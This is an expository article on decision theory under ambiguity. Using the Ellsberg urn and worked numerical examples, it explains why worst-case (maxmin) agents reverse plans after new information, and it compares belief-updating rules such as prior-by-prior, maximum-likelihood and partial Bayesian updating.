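# Dynamic inconsistency of ambiguity-averse agents and the incentive to lock in future choices

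## What is an ambiguity-averse agent, and what is consistency over time?

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which an agent cannot settle on one probability distribution. A gambler who knows only part of an urn's contents may face it, as may a doctor with conflicting studies of the same drug. A common model represents the agent's beliefs as a set of distributions and assumes that the agent judges each option by its lowest expected payoff under any of them. Such an agent can make a plan, learn something the plan already allowed for, and then want to do something else, which economists call dynamic inconsistency. An agent that foresees this has a reason to fix its later choices in advance.

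The subject grew out of a puzzle about one-off choices, with no learning in it at all.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people neither follow nor wish to follow the axioms of Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 theory infers a person's probabilities from the bets that the person prefers. The best known of these situations uses a single urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other sixty are blue or green, in a proportion nobody discloses. (Ellsberg's own colours were red, black and yellow.) Someone draws one ball, and the agent faces two separate choices:

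- a bet that pays 1 on red, or a bet that pays 1 on blue;
- bet f, which pays 1 on red or green, or bet g, which pays 1 on blue or green.

People usually take red in the first choice and g in the second. Each choice seems sensible on its own, since red has a known chance of 1/3 and g, "blue or green", a known chance of 2/3, while the chances of the rival bets depend on the unknown mix of blue and green. But no single probability distribution is consistent with both choices. If p_R, p_B and p_G are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring red to blue requires p_R > p_B. Preferring g to f requires p_B + p_G > p_R + p_G, and subtracting p_G from both sides leaves p_B > p_R, which contradicts the first inequality whatever the size of the prize.

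The two choices differ only in what both bets pay on a green ball, which is 0 in the first choice and 1 in the second. Under Savage's *sure-thing principle*, a payoff that two options share in some event should not influence the choice between them. Anyone who takes red over blue should therefore also take f over g, but people usually don't.

People who show the Ellsberg pattern do not seem to be simply making a mistake. Ellsberg put the problem to colleagues, gave them time to reconsider in the light of the axioms, and found that a number of them stood by their answers, including Savage "when last tested by me". Others, including the economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, kept to the axioms. This evidence was informal, but *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews controlled experiments that support it, with actuaries, executives and trade union leaders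 as well as students. In one series, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson varied the share of red balls from 20 to 50 per cent and found the Ellsberg pattern most often at 33 per cent, where the known and unknown chances are hardest to tell apart. But the aversion shrinks when subjects price each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side, and people tend to welcome ambiguity about a small chance of escaping a loss.

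### The worst-case rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler supplied the standard model in 1989. Under *maxmin expected utility*, the value of an option f is

V(f) = min over p in P of E_p[u(f)].

Here u is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent likes it. P is the *prior set*, the set of probability distributions the agent uses to evaluate its options, and p is any member of P. E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of option f under p, calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For each option, the agent finds the lowest expected utility under any distribution in P, then picks the option for which this value is highest. If P contains only one distribution, the rule is the same as maximizing ordinary expected utility.

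For the urn, we use the set of priors from *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002). Red has probability 1/3, blue has probability b, and green has probability 2/3 − b, where b can be anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2. This range corresponds to between 15 and 45 blue balls. We set u(1) = 1 and u(0) = 0, so expected utility equals the probability of winning.

| Bet | Pays 1 on | Chance of winning | Lowest chance over P |
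|---|---|---|---|
| Red | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | blue | b | 1/6 |
| f | red or green | 1 − b | 1/2 |
| g | blue or green | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent prefers red to blue and g to f, which is the pattern Ellsberg described. It evaluates the bet on blue as if the urn held 15 blue balls, but evaluates f as if the urn held 45. It doesn't use the same distribution for every bet, and this is what later makes its choices inconsistent over time.

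The number of blue balls could also be allowed to range from 0 to 60, as Machina and Siniscalchi do, and f then drops to 1/3. The narrower range of 15 to 45 suits a less extreme agent. Ellsberg had proposed a rule that averages an option's expected value under a best estimate with its worst expected value over the reasonable distributions. This rule is a special case of maxmin. Putting half the weight on an even split of blue and green and half on the full range of probabilities for blue, from 0 to 2/3, gives exactly the interval from 1/6 to 1/2. Such an agent acts as if the worst case were somewhat more likely than its best estimate implies, without necessarily expecting it.

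Gilboa and Schmeidler also worked out which conditions an agent's preferences must meet for the formula to describe them. Some are routine, such as transitivity, but two are especially important. The first is a weaker version of a condition in expected utility theory, where mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same value whatever happens. The second is *uncertainty aversion*, under which a mixture of two options is at least as good as either if the agent is indifferent between them. In the urn example, a bet on blue and a bet on green are worth 1/6 each. If a fair coin decides, after the draw, which of the two bets counts, the chance of winning is half of 2/3, or 1/3, however the sixty balls divide. The mixture is worth twice as much as either bet because this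 hedge removes the ambiguity.

Ambiguity aversion is different from risk aversion. A risk-averse agent dislikes a spread of outcomes even when it knows the odds, and the curvature of u represents that dislike. Someone with u(x) = √x values a fair coin toss for 100 or nothing at 5 units of utility, the same as a certain 25, and this calculation requires no set of priors. Given a single distribution with equal shares of the three colours, that person would be indifferent between f and g. An agent with linear u has no risk aversion, but with the prior set above it still prefers g. The urn separates the two attitudes because its bets have only two possible payoffs, so the curvature of u does not affect how the agent ranks them.

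### Acts, plans and information

A *state* is a full description of how the uncertainty turns out. In the urn example, the states are red, blue and green. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state. With the states in that order, f is the act (1, 0, 1) and g is (0, 1, 1). An *information structure* describes what the agent will learn and when. Technical papers call it a filtration, and it can be drawn as a tree whose branches split as the agent learns more. In the version of the urn that matters most below, the agent knows nothing about the draw at time 0, learns at time 1 whether the ball is green, and learns its exact colour at time 2.

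A *plan* specifies what to do at each later point, given what the agent has learned by then. Suppose that a green ball pays 1 automatically, and that if the ball is not green the agent must bet on red or on blue. The plan "if it is not green, bet on blue" pays 1 on blue or green and nothing on red, so it produces the act g. The plan to bet on red produces f. Treating a plan as equivalent to the act it produces is called *reduction*. Most of the literature adopts it, but Siniscalchi points out in *Two out of three ain't bad* that it is a substantive assumption. A person who cares about when the news arrives, as well as about the payoffs, would violate it.

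An agent has *dynamic consistency* if it later still wants to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. Suppose a walker plans on Friday to climb a hill on Saturday if the morning is dry and to visit a museum if it rains. If it rains and she goes to the museum, she is consistent, because her plan already allowed for rain. If it rains and she now prefers the hill, she is inconsistent. Epstein and Schneider state the condition by working from later preferences back to earlier ones. If two plans are the same up to now, and the agent will prefer the first next period whatever it learns, then it must also prefer the first now.

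In this literature, *consequentialism* means that a later choice depends only on what can still happen, not on forgone payoffs or past plans. This differs from the moral theory of the same name. For example, a diner who hears that the fish has sold out chooses between the lamb and the pasta without considering how much he would have enjoyed the fish. In the urn example, consequentialism requires an agent that knows the ball is not green to ignore what green would have paid.

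### The expected-utility benchmark

An agent with a single distribution p, which it revises by Bayes' rule, has both properties. The reason is the law of iterated expectations: an overall average equals the average of the averages within each group. Let E be an event, such as "not green", that the agent may learn has occurred. Then for any act h,

E_p[u(h)] = p(E) · E_p[u(h) | E] + p(not E) · E_p[u(h) | not E].

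Bayes' rule supplies the conditional expectations on the right. The first of them involves only what h pays inside E, and this is consequentialism. For dynamic consistency, suppose the agent judged h best at the start but on learning E would rather continue with k. Build a new plan that follows k inside E and h everywhere else. Its value at the start exceeds that of h by

p(E) · (E_p[u(k) | E] − E_p[u(h) | E]),

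which is positive if E had any chance of occurring. So h was not the best plan after all, and the supposition fails.

Suppose the agent is sure that the urn holds 36 blue balls and 24 green. Before learning anything, it gives f a 54/90 chance of winning and g a 60/90 chance, so it prefers g. If it learns that the ball is not green, 66 balls remain possible, 30 red and 36 blue. The chances are now 30/66 for f and 36/66 for g, so it still prefers g. Averaging over whether the ball is green gives f a value of (66/90)(30/66) + (24/90)(1) = 54/90, as before. The green balls add the same 24/90 to both bets, so they cancel out of the comparison. With a set of priors, they may not cancel, because the distribution that is worst for a plan as a whole may not be the worst for each of its branches.

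The benchmark also assumes that the agent discounts future payoffs at a constant rate. The best-known form of dynamic inconsistency comes from dropping that assumption. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, the weight on a future payoff falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose a payment t weeks away has weight 1/(1 + 0.2t). The agent then prefers 100 today to 110 next week, which is worth about 92 today. A year in advance, the same two payments are worth about 8.8 and 9.5, so the agent plans to wait for the 110. When the year has passed, it takes the 100 instead. The agent has learned nothing new and faced no uncertainty. Its choice changed only because the relative weights on the two dates shifted as the dates drew near.

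A worst-case agent is inconsistent for a different reason. Between time 0 and time 1 the agent receives new information, which changes the distribution that counts as worst. Discounting plays no part in this. Epstein and Schneider assume geometric discounting, in which each extra period of delay multiplies the weight on a payoff by the same factor, so the relative weight of two dates is the same whenever the agent compares them. In the urn example, f and g pay on the same day, so discounting cannot affect the choice between them. Without the news, the agent would go on preferring g.

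### Where ambiguity breaks the benchmark

Savage inferred an agent's later preferences from its present ones. In his method, an agent would prefer one option to another after learning E if it prefers that option now, when the two have the same payoff outside E. Under the sure-thing principle, it doesn't matter what that common payoff is. But it does matter for an agent that gives the usual Ellsberg answers. When E is "not green", the agent prefers red to blue if green pays nothing and blue to red if green pays 1, so the method gives opposite answers about the same later choice.

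This problem is not limited to one method. Siniscalchi explains that, given reduction, consequentialism and dynamic consistency together are equivalent to the sure-thing principle combined with Savage's way of defining later preferences. Ambiguity-averse choices violate the sure-thing principle, so at least one of consequentialism and dynamic consistency must fail somewhere. A theorist can restrict the prior set to suit a particular information structure (a condition called rectangularity), let forgone payoffs matter, or accept that the agent will sometimes abandon its plans.

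Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that the awkwardness of these options should make people embarrassed by their Ellsberg choices. Siniscalchi replies that attitudes to ambiguity are a matter of taste, like attitudes to risk, and that an agent which has thought its preferences over and kept them has made no mistake by its own standards. This reply counts against the charge of irrationality, but an agent that keeps both consequentialism and the set of priors above will still face the conflict as soon as it learns whether the ball is green.

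## Why does new information reverse a worst-case plan?

In the urn example, the agent at first prefers g, the bet on blue or green, to f, the bet on red or green. After the draw, it learns that the ball is not green and now prefers f, even though it knew from the start that it might learn this.

### The urn, step by step

Epstein and Schneider use this case to show that dynamic consistency can be hard to reconcile with ambiguity. Before any news, g is worth 2/3 and f is worth 1/2, which is f's chance of winning if the urn holds 45 blue balls.

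What the agent prefers after the news depends on how it revises the prior set. Epstein and Schneider use *prior-by-prior updating*, which applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the set. (Other rules exist, and some of them avoid the reversal.) If the ball is not green, f wins only on red and g only on blue. Under a distribution that gives blue probability b, their chances are now

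P(red | not green) = (1/3) / (1/3 + b) and P(blue | not green) = b / (1/3 + b).

Counting balls gives the same numbers. If the urn holds 45 blue balls, then 75 balls are not green, and 30 of those are red, so f wins with probability 30/75, or 2/5. If it holds 15 blue balls, then 45 balls are not green, and g wins with probability 15/45, or 1/3. These are the worst cases for f and g, and f's is better.

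| What the agent knows | Value of f | Worst case for f | Value of g | Worst case for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 45 blue balls | 2/3 | all numbers equally bad |
| The ball is not green | 2/5 | 45 blue balls | 1/3 | 15 blue balls |
| The ball is green | 1 | all numbers equally bad | 1 | all numbers equally bad |

If the answer is "green", both bets win, so the agent is indifferent between them. So f is at least as good as g after either answer, and strictly better after one of them. A dynamically consistent agent would therefore have preferred f from the start.

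The reversal does not require much ambiguity. Let m and M be the smallest and largest numbers of blue balls that the agent allows for. Before the news, the agent prefers g if M is more than 30. After "not green", it prefers f if 30/(30 + M) is greater than m/(30 + m), which simplifies to mM < 900. An agent that is sure the urn holds between 29 and 31 blue balls narrowly meets both conditions, since after the news f is worth about 0.4918 and g about 0.4915. An agent that allows for 25 to 45 blue balls is far less certain about the urn, but it still prefers g after the news.

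### How the agent loses its hedge

The initial value of g has two parts, one for each answer the agent might hear. With 15 blue balls, half the balls in the urn are green, and the chance of winning is

(45/90)(1/3) + (45/90)(1) = 2/3.

With 45 blue balls, only 15 are green, and the chance is

(75/90)(3/5) + (15/90)(1) = 2/3.

If fewer balls are blue, more are green, so the agent gains on green exactly what it loses on blue. The green payoff is a hedge against the unknown number of blue balls. Once the agent learns that the drawn ball is not green, it loses this hedge and has only a bet on blue, whose worst case is poor.

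The green payoff has the opposite effect on f. The agent knows that 30 balls are red, so a bet on red alone has a known chance of winning. Adding a payoff on green makes that chance unknown.

The initial preference for g depends on how large a hedge the green payoff provides. Suppose that utility is linear and that a green ball pays x, between 0 and 1, whichever bet the agent has chosen. Before the news, betting on red is worth 1/3 + x/6 and betting on blue is worth 1/6 + x/2, so the two are equal at x = 1/2. If x is smaller, the agent plans to bet on red and does so, but if x is larger, the agent plans to bet on blue and then switches to red. After "not green", the agent prefers red for any value of x because the agent can no longer receive x.

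An agent with a single distribution also loses the green payoff when it learns that the ball is not green, but that payoff cancels out when it compares f and g. A worst-case agent assumes there are only 15 green balls when it evaluates f, but not when it evaluates g, so the payoff doesn't cancel.

### The sure-thing principle and "two out of three"

The urn agent could avoid the reversal by remembering why it had chosen blue, but consequentialism rules this out. After learning "not green", an agent that satisfies consequentialism ranks red and blue the same way whether green would have paid 0 or 1. If the agent is also dynamically consistent, its initial ranking of the two plans must match that later ranking. The initial ranking therefore cannot depend on what green pays, which is what the sure-thing principle requires here. The usual Ellsberg answers do depend on green's payoff, so people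 who give them can satisfy consequentialism or dynamic consistency here, but not both.

Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, works through a similar urn and gives a precise version of the general result that these two conditions are equivalent to the sure-thing principle combined with Savage's method. In this version, the principle has to hold only for events that the agent may learn about, so someone who gives Ellsberg's answers and hears nothing before the payout has no conflict. Siniscalchi calls the result a folk theorem because versions of it go back to Savage. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, formally proved the link between dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating.

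Savage used the name "sure-thing principle" more loosely. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that he introduced it as an informal idea about dominance and used it to motivate a formal postulate, P2, about payoffs that two options share. The informal idea is that if you would prefer one option after learning that an event has happened, and also after learning that it has not, you should prefer it now. Someone might reject P2 as too technical to be binding and still find the informal idea hard to give up. The urn agent violates both. It starts out preferring g, but would be content with f whichever answer it heard.

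An agent's plans can reverse even when it knows the odds. Siniscalchi also describes an agent that draws from 100 numbered balls and knows every probability exactly, but its plans still reverse because it weights those probabilities in a way that violates the sure-thing principle. Ambiguity aversion is one reason an agent might violate the principle, and the reversals follow from the violation.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi presents the result as a trade-off among complete freedom in modelling attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency. A theory can have any two in full, or some of all three. Epstein and Schneider limit the freedom in modelling by restricting the prior set. The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff give up consequentialism. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency and assumes that the agent foresees its later choices.

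Siniscalchi denies that an agent of this last kind contradicts itself. At time 0, the urn agent would rather commit to a bet on blue than to a bet on red. At time 1, if it has not committed, it would rather bet on red. These preferences are about different things, and dynamic consistency is the additional assumption that they agree, which would be unnecessary if they had to agree logically. This defence seems right but limited, because the agent still ends up with a bet that it had ranked lower at the start.

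### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain the reversal by considering when an imagined opponent chooses the worst case. The opponent is a bookie who picks a distribution from the prior set and gains whatever the agent loses. In what we can call the *early game*, the bookie picks before anyone learns the new information and cannot change the choice afterwards. In the *late game*, the bookie picks after learning the information. The agent acts after learning it in both games.

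Each game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Grünwald and Halpern prove that in an equilibrium of the early game, the agent follows the plan with the best worst case before the news. In an equilibrium of the late game, the agent makes the choice with the best worst case after updating each prior on the news.

In the early version, the bookie fills the urn before the draw. The agent secures a 2/3 chance of winning by planning to bet on blue. The bookie can hold the agent to 2/3 by putting in at least 30 blue balls. With fewer, a plan to bet on red would win more than 2/3 of the time. So when the agent hears "not green", it can infer that blue is at least as likely as red, and it has no reason to switch.

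In the late version, the bookie waits for the news "not green" before choosing the number of blue balls, so the agent can no longer infer anything from the bookie's interests at the start. Betting on red secures 2/5 and betting on blue secures 1/3. Grünwald and Halpern also let the agent randomize, and tossing a fair coin between red and blue secures 1/2, because one of the two colours must win. The agent therefore abandons its plan to bet on blue, switching to red if it cannot randomize and to the coin toss if it can. Before the news, however, a plan to toss the coin is worth only 7/12, compared with 2/3 for the plan to bet on blue.

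Suppose an agent ranks plans by their worst case at time 0, then updates each of its priors separately at time 1 and applies the same rule again. Its plan changes because it is playing the early game at time 0 and the late game at time 1. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that "there is no real inconsistency here", provided the agent is clear about which game it faces and uses the strategy for that game throughout.

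For a physical urn, the early game looks like the better description, since nobody changes the number of blue balls after the draw. But as Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge, most agents face no bookie and simply don't know which distribution is correct. Staying in the early game also has a drawback. Suppose that green pays nothing. The agent then plans to bet on red, which secures 1/3, and the bookie holds it to 1/3 by putting in at most 30 blue balls. On hearing "not green", the agent must now treat blue as *no more* likely than red, whereas it had to treat blue as *no less* likely than red when green paid 1. The two cases differ only in the payoff on green, which the agent can no longer receive, so the agent has kept its plan by giving up consequentialism.

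Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, make a related point about statistical rules, using examples such as a drug regulator that publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug whose trial data meet all its conditions. They show that if the early game has an equilibrium, the rule with the best worst case is also the best rule for an agent with one particular prior, which they call least favourable. An agent who updates that prior will still support the original rule after any data the prior allows for. But the least favourable prior depends on the options available and may not match what the decision maker believes once the data are in. A decision maker who finds the updated prior implausible has a reason to abandon the rule.

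The late game has its own difficulty, which Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, illustrates with a decision about a new policy. The policy is equally likely to be harmful, with an expected effect of −t, or beneficial, with an expected effect of t, where t is unknown but between 1 and 3. Approving it therefore has an expected effect of 0, whatever t is. Now suppose a study will correctly identify whether the policy is harmful or beneficial with probability 3/4. After a good result, the expected effect is t/2, and the worst case is 1/2, at t = 1. After a bad result, it is −t/2, and the worst case is −3/2, at t = 3. The two results are equally likely, so approving the policy regardless of the study now has an average worst-case value of −1/2.

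No single value of t gives that answer. An opponent who had to choose t before the study could not use 1 after good news and 3 after bad news. With a perfectly accurate study, the average falls to −1, so the discrepancy grows as the study becomes more accurate. Lim objects that judging the policy this way brings in beliefs the decision maker never held, and instead uses the worst-case rule applied before the data as the benchmark. In the urn, that benchmark favours g, but an agent that follows it after "not green" must still explain why a payoff it can no longer receive should affect its bet.

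### When any news makes the agent less sure

In the urn example, the agent switches after one of the two possible answers. In other cases, it can be certain in advance that it will switch. This can happen through *dilation*, in which every possible observation widens the range of probabilities the agent gives to some event.

*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) illustrates dilation with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads with an unknown probability p. Before seeing either coin, the agent can work out the chance that they will match:

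(1/2)p + (1/2)(1 − p) = 1/2.

Before the agent sees the first coin, the unknown p cancels and the probability of a match is exactly 1/2. Once the agent sees the first coin, the probability is p if it landed heads and 1 − p if it landed tails. When p could be anything from 0 to 1, either result widens the probability from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. As in the urn, the agent had a hedge, because a high p makes a match more likely after heads and less likely after tails. Seeing the first coin removes the hedge by ruling out one of these cases.

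Under the worst-case rule, new information can reverse a choice. Suppose the agent knows that p is between 0.3 and 0.7, and can choose either a bet that pays 1 if the coins match or a certain 0.4. Before seeing either coin, the agent values the bet at 0.5 and prefers it. After seeing the first coin, whether heads or tails, the agent values the bet at 0.3 and prefers the certain 0.4. Whenever every possible observation lowers the worst-case probability of an event, a certain payment between the old and new values of a bet on that event will produce the same reversal.

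A reversal does not require dilation, however. In the urn, learning "not green" changes the chance of winning with g from exactly 2/3 to a range from 1/3 to 3/5, but learning "green" changes it to exactly 1.

Grünwald and Halpern give a case in which the agent would do better to ignore what it sees. Two thirds of the tickets in a box are numbered 1 and the rest 0. A ticket is drawn at random, and the agent has to guess its number after seeing a light that may depend on the number in any way. Under the worst-case rule, the best plan is to guess 1 regardless of the light, which is wrong one time in three. But once the agent sees the light, whether on or off, the chance that the ticket is a 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that updates each of its priors separately therefore tosses a fair coin between the two guesses and is wrong half the time.

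Theorists disagree about whether dilation is itself a fault. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* treats it as a problem with ordinary sets of probabilities and proposes adding further levels of confidence. Grünwald and Halpern think dilation can be quite reasonable, and that the trouble comes from combining it with a worst-case rule. The examples support their view. If the agent has no idea how the light relates to the ticket, a wide range after seeing the light accurately reflects its ignorance, and the harm comes when the agent acts on the bottom of that range.

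Dilation also conflicts with the Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) draws this contrast. In the coin example, looking at the first coin is free, but it leads the agent to accept a payment of 0.4 in place of a bet it had valued at 0.5. An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid looking or to place the bet first.

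## Does the reversal depend on how beliefs are revised?

The urn agent switched to red after updating each of its priors separately and keeping them all. But the news "not green" is more likely if the urn has 45 blue balls than if it has 15, so the agent might reasonably have dropped some priors on hearing it. Dropping priors changes which plans the agent abandons, but the agent still abandons some unless it also takes account of its past plan or of payoffs it can no longer receive, which a later section considers.

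Prior-by-prior updating is the usual baseline, and it preserves one kind of consistency. After learning "not green", the agent values a bet on blue at 1/3. Before the news, consider a plan that pays 1/3 on green and otherwise bets on blue. Its worst case is 15 blue balls, where it is worth 15/90 + (45/90)(1/3) = 1/3, so the agent is also indifferent between this plan and a certain 1/3. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, credits C. P. Pires with proving that, among consequentialist worst-case agents, only those that update prior by prior always have this consistency. The property applies to comparisons with a certain payment that the agent also receives if the event doesn't occur, so it doesn't prevent the agent from reversing its choice between red and blue.

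### Keeping only the priors that fit the news

Under *maximum-likelihood updating*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatized in 1993, the agent keeps only the priors that gave the news the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. In the urn example, "not green" has probability 1/3 + b, which is highest when b is 1/2, so the agent keeps only the prior with 45 blue balls. Red is still worth 2/5, but blue is now worth 45/75, or 3/5, so the agent carries out its plan to bet on blue.

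Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, gives the intuition for a similar urn, where drawing a ball that isn't green suggests that blue balls outnumber green ones. This evidence is weak, because such a draw is only 5/3 times as likely with 45 blue balls as with 15. Yet after a single draw, the agent treats every number of blue balls except 45 as impossible.

The reversal also now occurs with a different bet. If green pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red but prefers blue after learning "not green". Its initial ranking of red and blue changes when the payoff on green passes 1/2, but its later ranking ignores that payoff. So unless the news leaves the agent indifferent, its ranking must reverse for some payoffs on green.

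Suleymanov's own model shows that the agent need not be averse to ambiguity. The agent acts on a single best guess but considers other priors plausible. It initially guesses that the three colours are equally likely, so it is indifferent between red and blue. When told "not green", it switches to the plausible prior that best fits the news, here an urn with no green balls, and strictly prefers blue.

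### A threshold for dropping priors

Kovach proposes *partial Bayesian updating*, which has both rules as special cases. After learning that an event E has occurred, the agent keeps a prior p if

p(E) ≥ ρ · max over q in P of q(E),

and updates the priors it has kept by Bayes' rule. The threshold ρ lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from one event to another. At 0 the agent keeps every prior, as in prior-by-prior updating, and at 1 it keeps only the best-fitting ones, as in maximum-likelihood updating.

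In Kovach's example, a saver named Kate consults three experts about whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink. She then learns that it is not growing. The experts had given this probabilities of 5/12, 10/12 and 11/12. If she updates prior by prior, she trusts the first expert as much as the third. If she uses maximum likelihood, she ignores the second expert, whose forecast was almost as good as the third's. With a threshold of 0.8, she ignores only the first expert.

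In the urn example, at most 75 balls are not green, so the agent keeps every composition with at least 75ρ non-green balls.

| Threshold ρ | Blue balls still possible | Value of red | Value of blue | The plan reverses if green pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (prior-by-prior) | 15 to 45 | 2/5 | 1/3 | more than 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 20 to 45 | 2/5 | 2/5 | (tie) |
| 0.8 | 30 to 45 | 2/5 | 1/2 | less than 1/2 |
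| 1 (maximum likelihood) | 45 | 2/5 | 3/5 | less than 1/2 |

At a threshold of exactly 2/3, the agent is indifferent after the news and could follow either plan. But the tie depends on the two bets having equal prizes, and a slightly larger prize on red would break it.

*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) proposes another compromise, in which the agent moves its whole prior set part of the way towards the best-fitting priors before applying Bayes' rule. In the urn, this raises the smallest possible number of blue balls from 15 towards 45. Moving one sixth of the way produces the same tie, and moving any further favours blue.

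An intermediate threshold can also cause a reversal that neither extreme would. Kovach describes an urn of red, blue and yellow balls. The prior set contains three distributions, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and all their mixtures. A bet on red is initially worth 0.1 and a bet on blue 0.2, so the agent prefers blue. If it learns that the ball is not yellow, prior-by-prior updating makes both bets worth 0.25 and maximum likelihood makes both worth 0.5. With a threshold of 1/2, the agent drops the third distribution, which had given "not yellow" a probability of only 0.4, but keeps some mixtures that include it. The lowest probability is then 0.3 for red and 0.25 for blue, so the agent switches to red. Kovach regards this as a reasonable inference, and it is hard to fault an agent for losing confidence in a prior that predicted badly. But the agent could foresee the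 change and, given its initial valuations, would want to prevent it.

The order in which an agent learns facts can also matter. Suppose there are four states with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 − β, 1/4 + 2β and 1/4 − β, where β is between 0 and 1/8. An agent that uses maximum likelihood and learns at once that the state is one of the first two concludes that β is 0 and gives each a chance of 1/2. If it first learns only that the fourth state is ruled out, it concludes that β is 1/8. When it then learns that the third is also ruled out, it gives the second state a chance of 1/3. The agent would choose a bet on the second state over a certain 0.4 in the first case and the certain 0.4 in the second, although it ends up with the same information. Kovach finds that prior-by-prior updating is the only partial Bayesian rule that is sure to avoid this dependence on order.

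### When the ambiguous urn becomes more attractive

Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, raises a different objection to dropping priors. Two urns each hold one black ball, one white ball and a third ball that is either black or white. A fair coin decided the colour of the third ball in the risky urn. The agent doesn't know how the third ball in the ambiguous urn was chosen, so its prior set includes every probability from 0 to 1 that this ball is black. A bet on drawing black is worth 1/2 with the risky urn and 1/3 with the ambiguous one.

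Someone then draws a black ball from each urn and puts it back. For the risky urn, the chance that the third ball is black rises to 2/3, so the bet is now worth (2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(1/3) = 5/9. For the ambiguous urn, Heyen uses a threshold of 4/5. A prior that gave the third ball a chance q of being black gave the draw a probability of (1 + q)/3, so the agent keeps only priors with q of at least 3/5. Bayes' rule updates these to values of q from 3/4 to 1. In the worst case, the bet is worth (3/4)(2/3) + (1/4)(1/3) = 7/12, which is more than 5/9, so the ambiguity-averse agent prefers the ambiguous urn after seeing the same evidence from both.

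Heyen does not count this as dynamic inconsistency, because the agent only ever bets on the next ball and has no plan to abandon. It happens because an agent who starts with more priors can have a narrower, more favourable set after the draw. A second agent, for example, starts with values of q between 1/4 and 3/4. This agent values the ambiguous bet at 5/12 before the draw, which is more than the first agent does, but at 11/21 afterwards, which is less than the first agent's 7/12. The first agent's priors included the extreme q = 1, which fits a black draw best, and many moderate priors fall below the threshold when measured against it.

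A threshold below 3/4 would have prevented the switch here, but Heyen proves that for any threshold above 0, some urn and series of draws produce a similar switch. Heyen's alternative is to return to prior-by-prior updating. In the same example, however, the prior with q = 0 then stays at 0 no matter how many black balls the agent sees, so the ambiguous bet is always worth 1/3. To learn anything, the agent must leave such certain priors out of its set from the start.

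### When using data is worse than ignoring them

The test in these examples is whether a rule keeps the agent's choices consistent with one another. Cheng (2022), in *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty*, instead asks whether the agent does better under the true probabilities than it would by ignoring the data.

In Cheng's example, Netflix must recommend either a standard film, which each user likes with probability 1/2, or a personalized one. If the personalized film is a poor match, each user likes it with probability 1/3. If it is a good match, each user likes it with a probability of at least 0.6, which can differ between users. Without data, Netflix would choose the standard film under the worst-case rule, because 1/2 is higher than the personalized film's lowest possible probability of 1/3.

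Suppose the personalized film is a poor match, and Netflix has shown it to many users, a third of whom liked it. For every three users, the true explanation gives the data a probability of (1/3)(2/3)(2/3), or about 0.148. A false explanation is that the film is a good match, with those who liked it certain to do so and the others each having a 0.6 chance. This gives a probability of 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The advantage multiplies with each group of three, so after 300 users the false explanation fits about 2,200 times better. Under maximum-likelihood updating, Netflix then discards the true explanation and recommends the personalized film, which a third of users like instead of half. Any fixed positive threshold eventually has the same effect, as does Bayesian updating with a uniform prior over all the possible explanations.

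Prior-by-prior updating avoids the harm because Netflix learns nothing from past responses. Under any one explanation, users respond independently, so past responses don't change the prediction for the next user. Netflix would keep recommending the standard film even if 90 per cent of users had liked the personalized one.

A worst-case agent that expected to use maximum likelihood would therefore want to commit to the standard film before collecting any data. Prior-by-prior updating can also make an agent want to commit in other problems, such as the one with the tickets and the light. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) shows that the loss from using a signal like the light grows as the initial probability approaches 0 or 1. If 95 per cent of the tickets carry a 1, an agent that looks at the light reduces its chance of being right from 95 to 50 per cent. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that,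 for some sets of priors, no updating method has every desirable property.

Cheng's remedy is to keep the explanations whose average probability of a like, over the users sampled, is close to the share who did like the film. With enough data, this almost surely keeps the true explanation. In *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, Cheng (2023) proves that if the agent drops the true explanation, it does worse in some choice between an uncertain option and a certain payment than if it had ignored the data. If the agent keeps the true explanation, it never does worse in such choices.

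The guarantee does not extend to all choices. Suppose Netflix can include a film, which pays 1 if a user likes it and −1 if not, or remove it, which pays 0 if the user would have liked it and 1 if not. Either every user likes it with probability 1/3, or each user's probability is 3/5 or 1. Without data, Netflix removes the film. If the true probability is always 3/5, the data rule out 1/3 and Netflix includes the film. Its expected payoff is then 1/5, but removing the film would have yielded 2/5. Netflix therefore decides worse with data, even though its prior set has shrunk and still contains the truth. Cheng shows that only an agent that has in effect identified the true probabilities can be sure of avoiding such cases.

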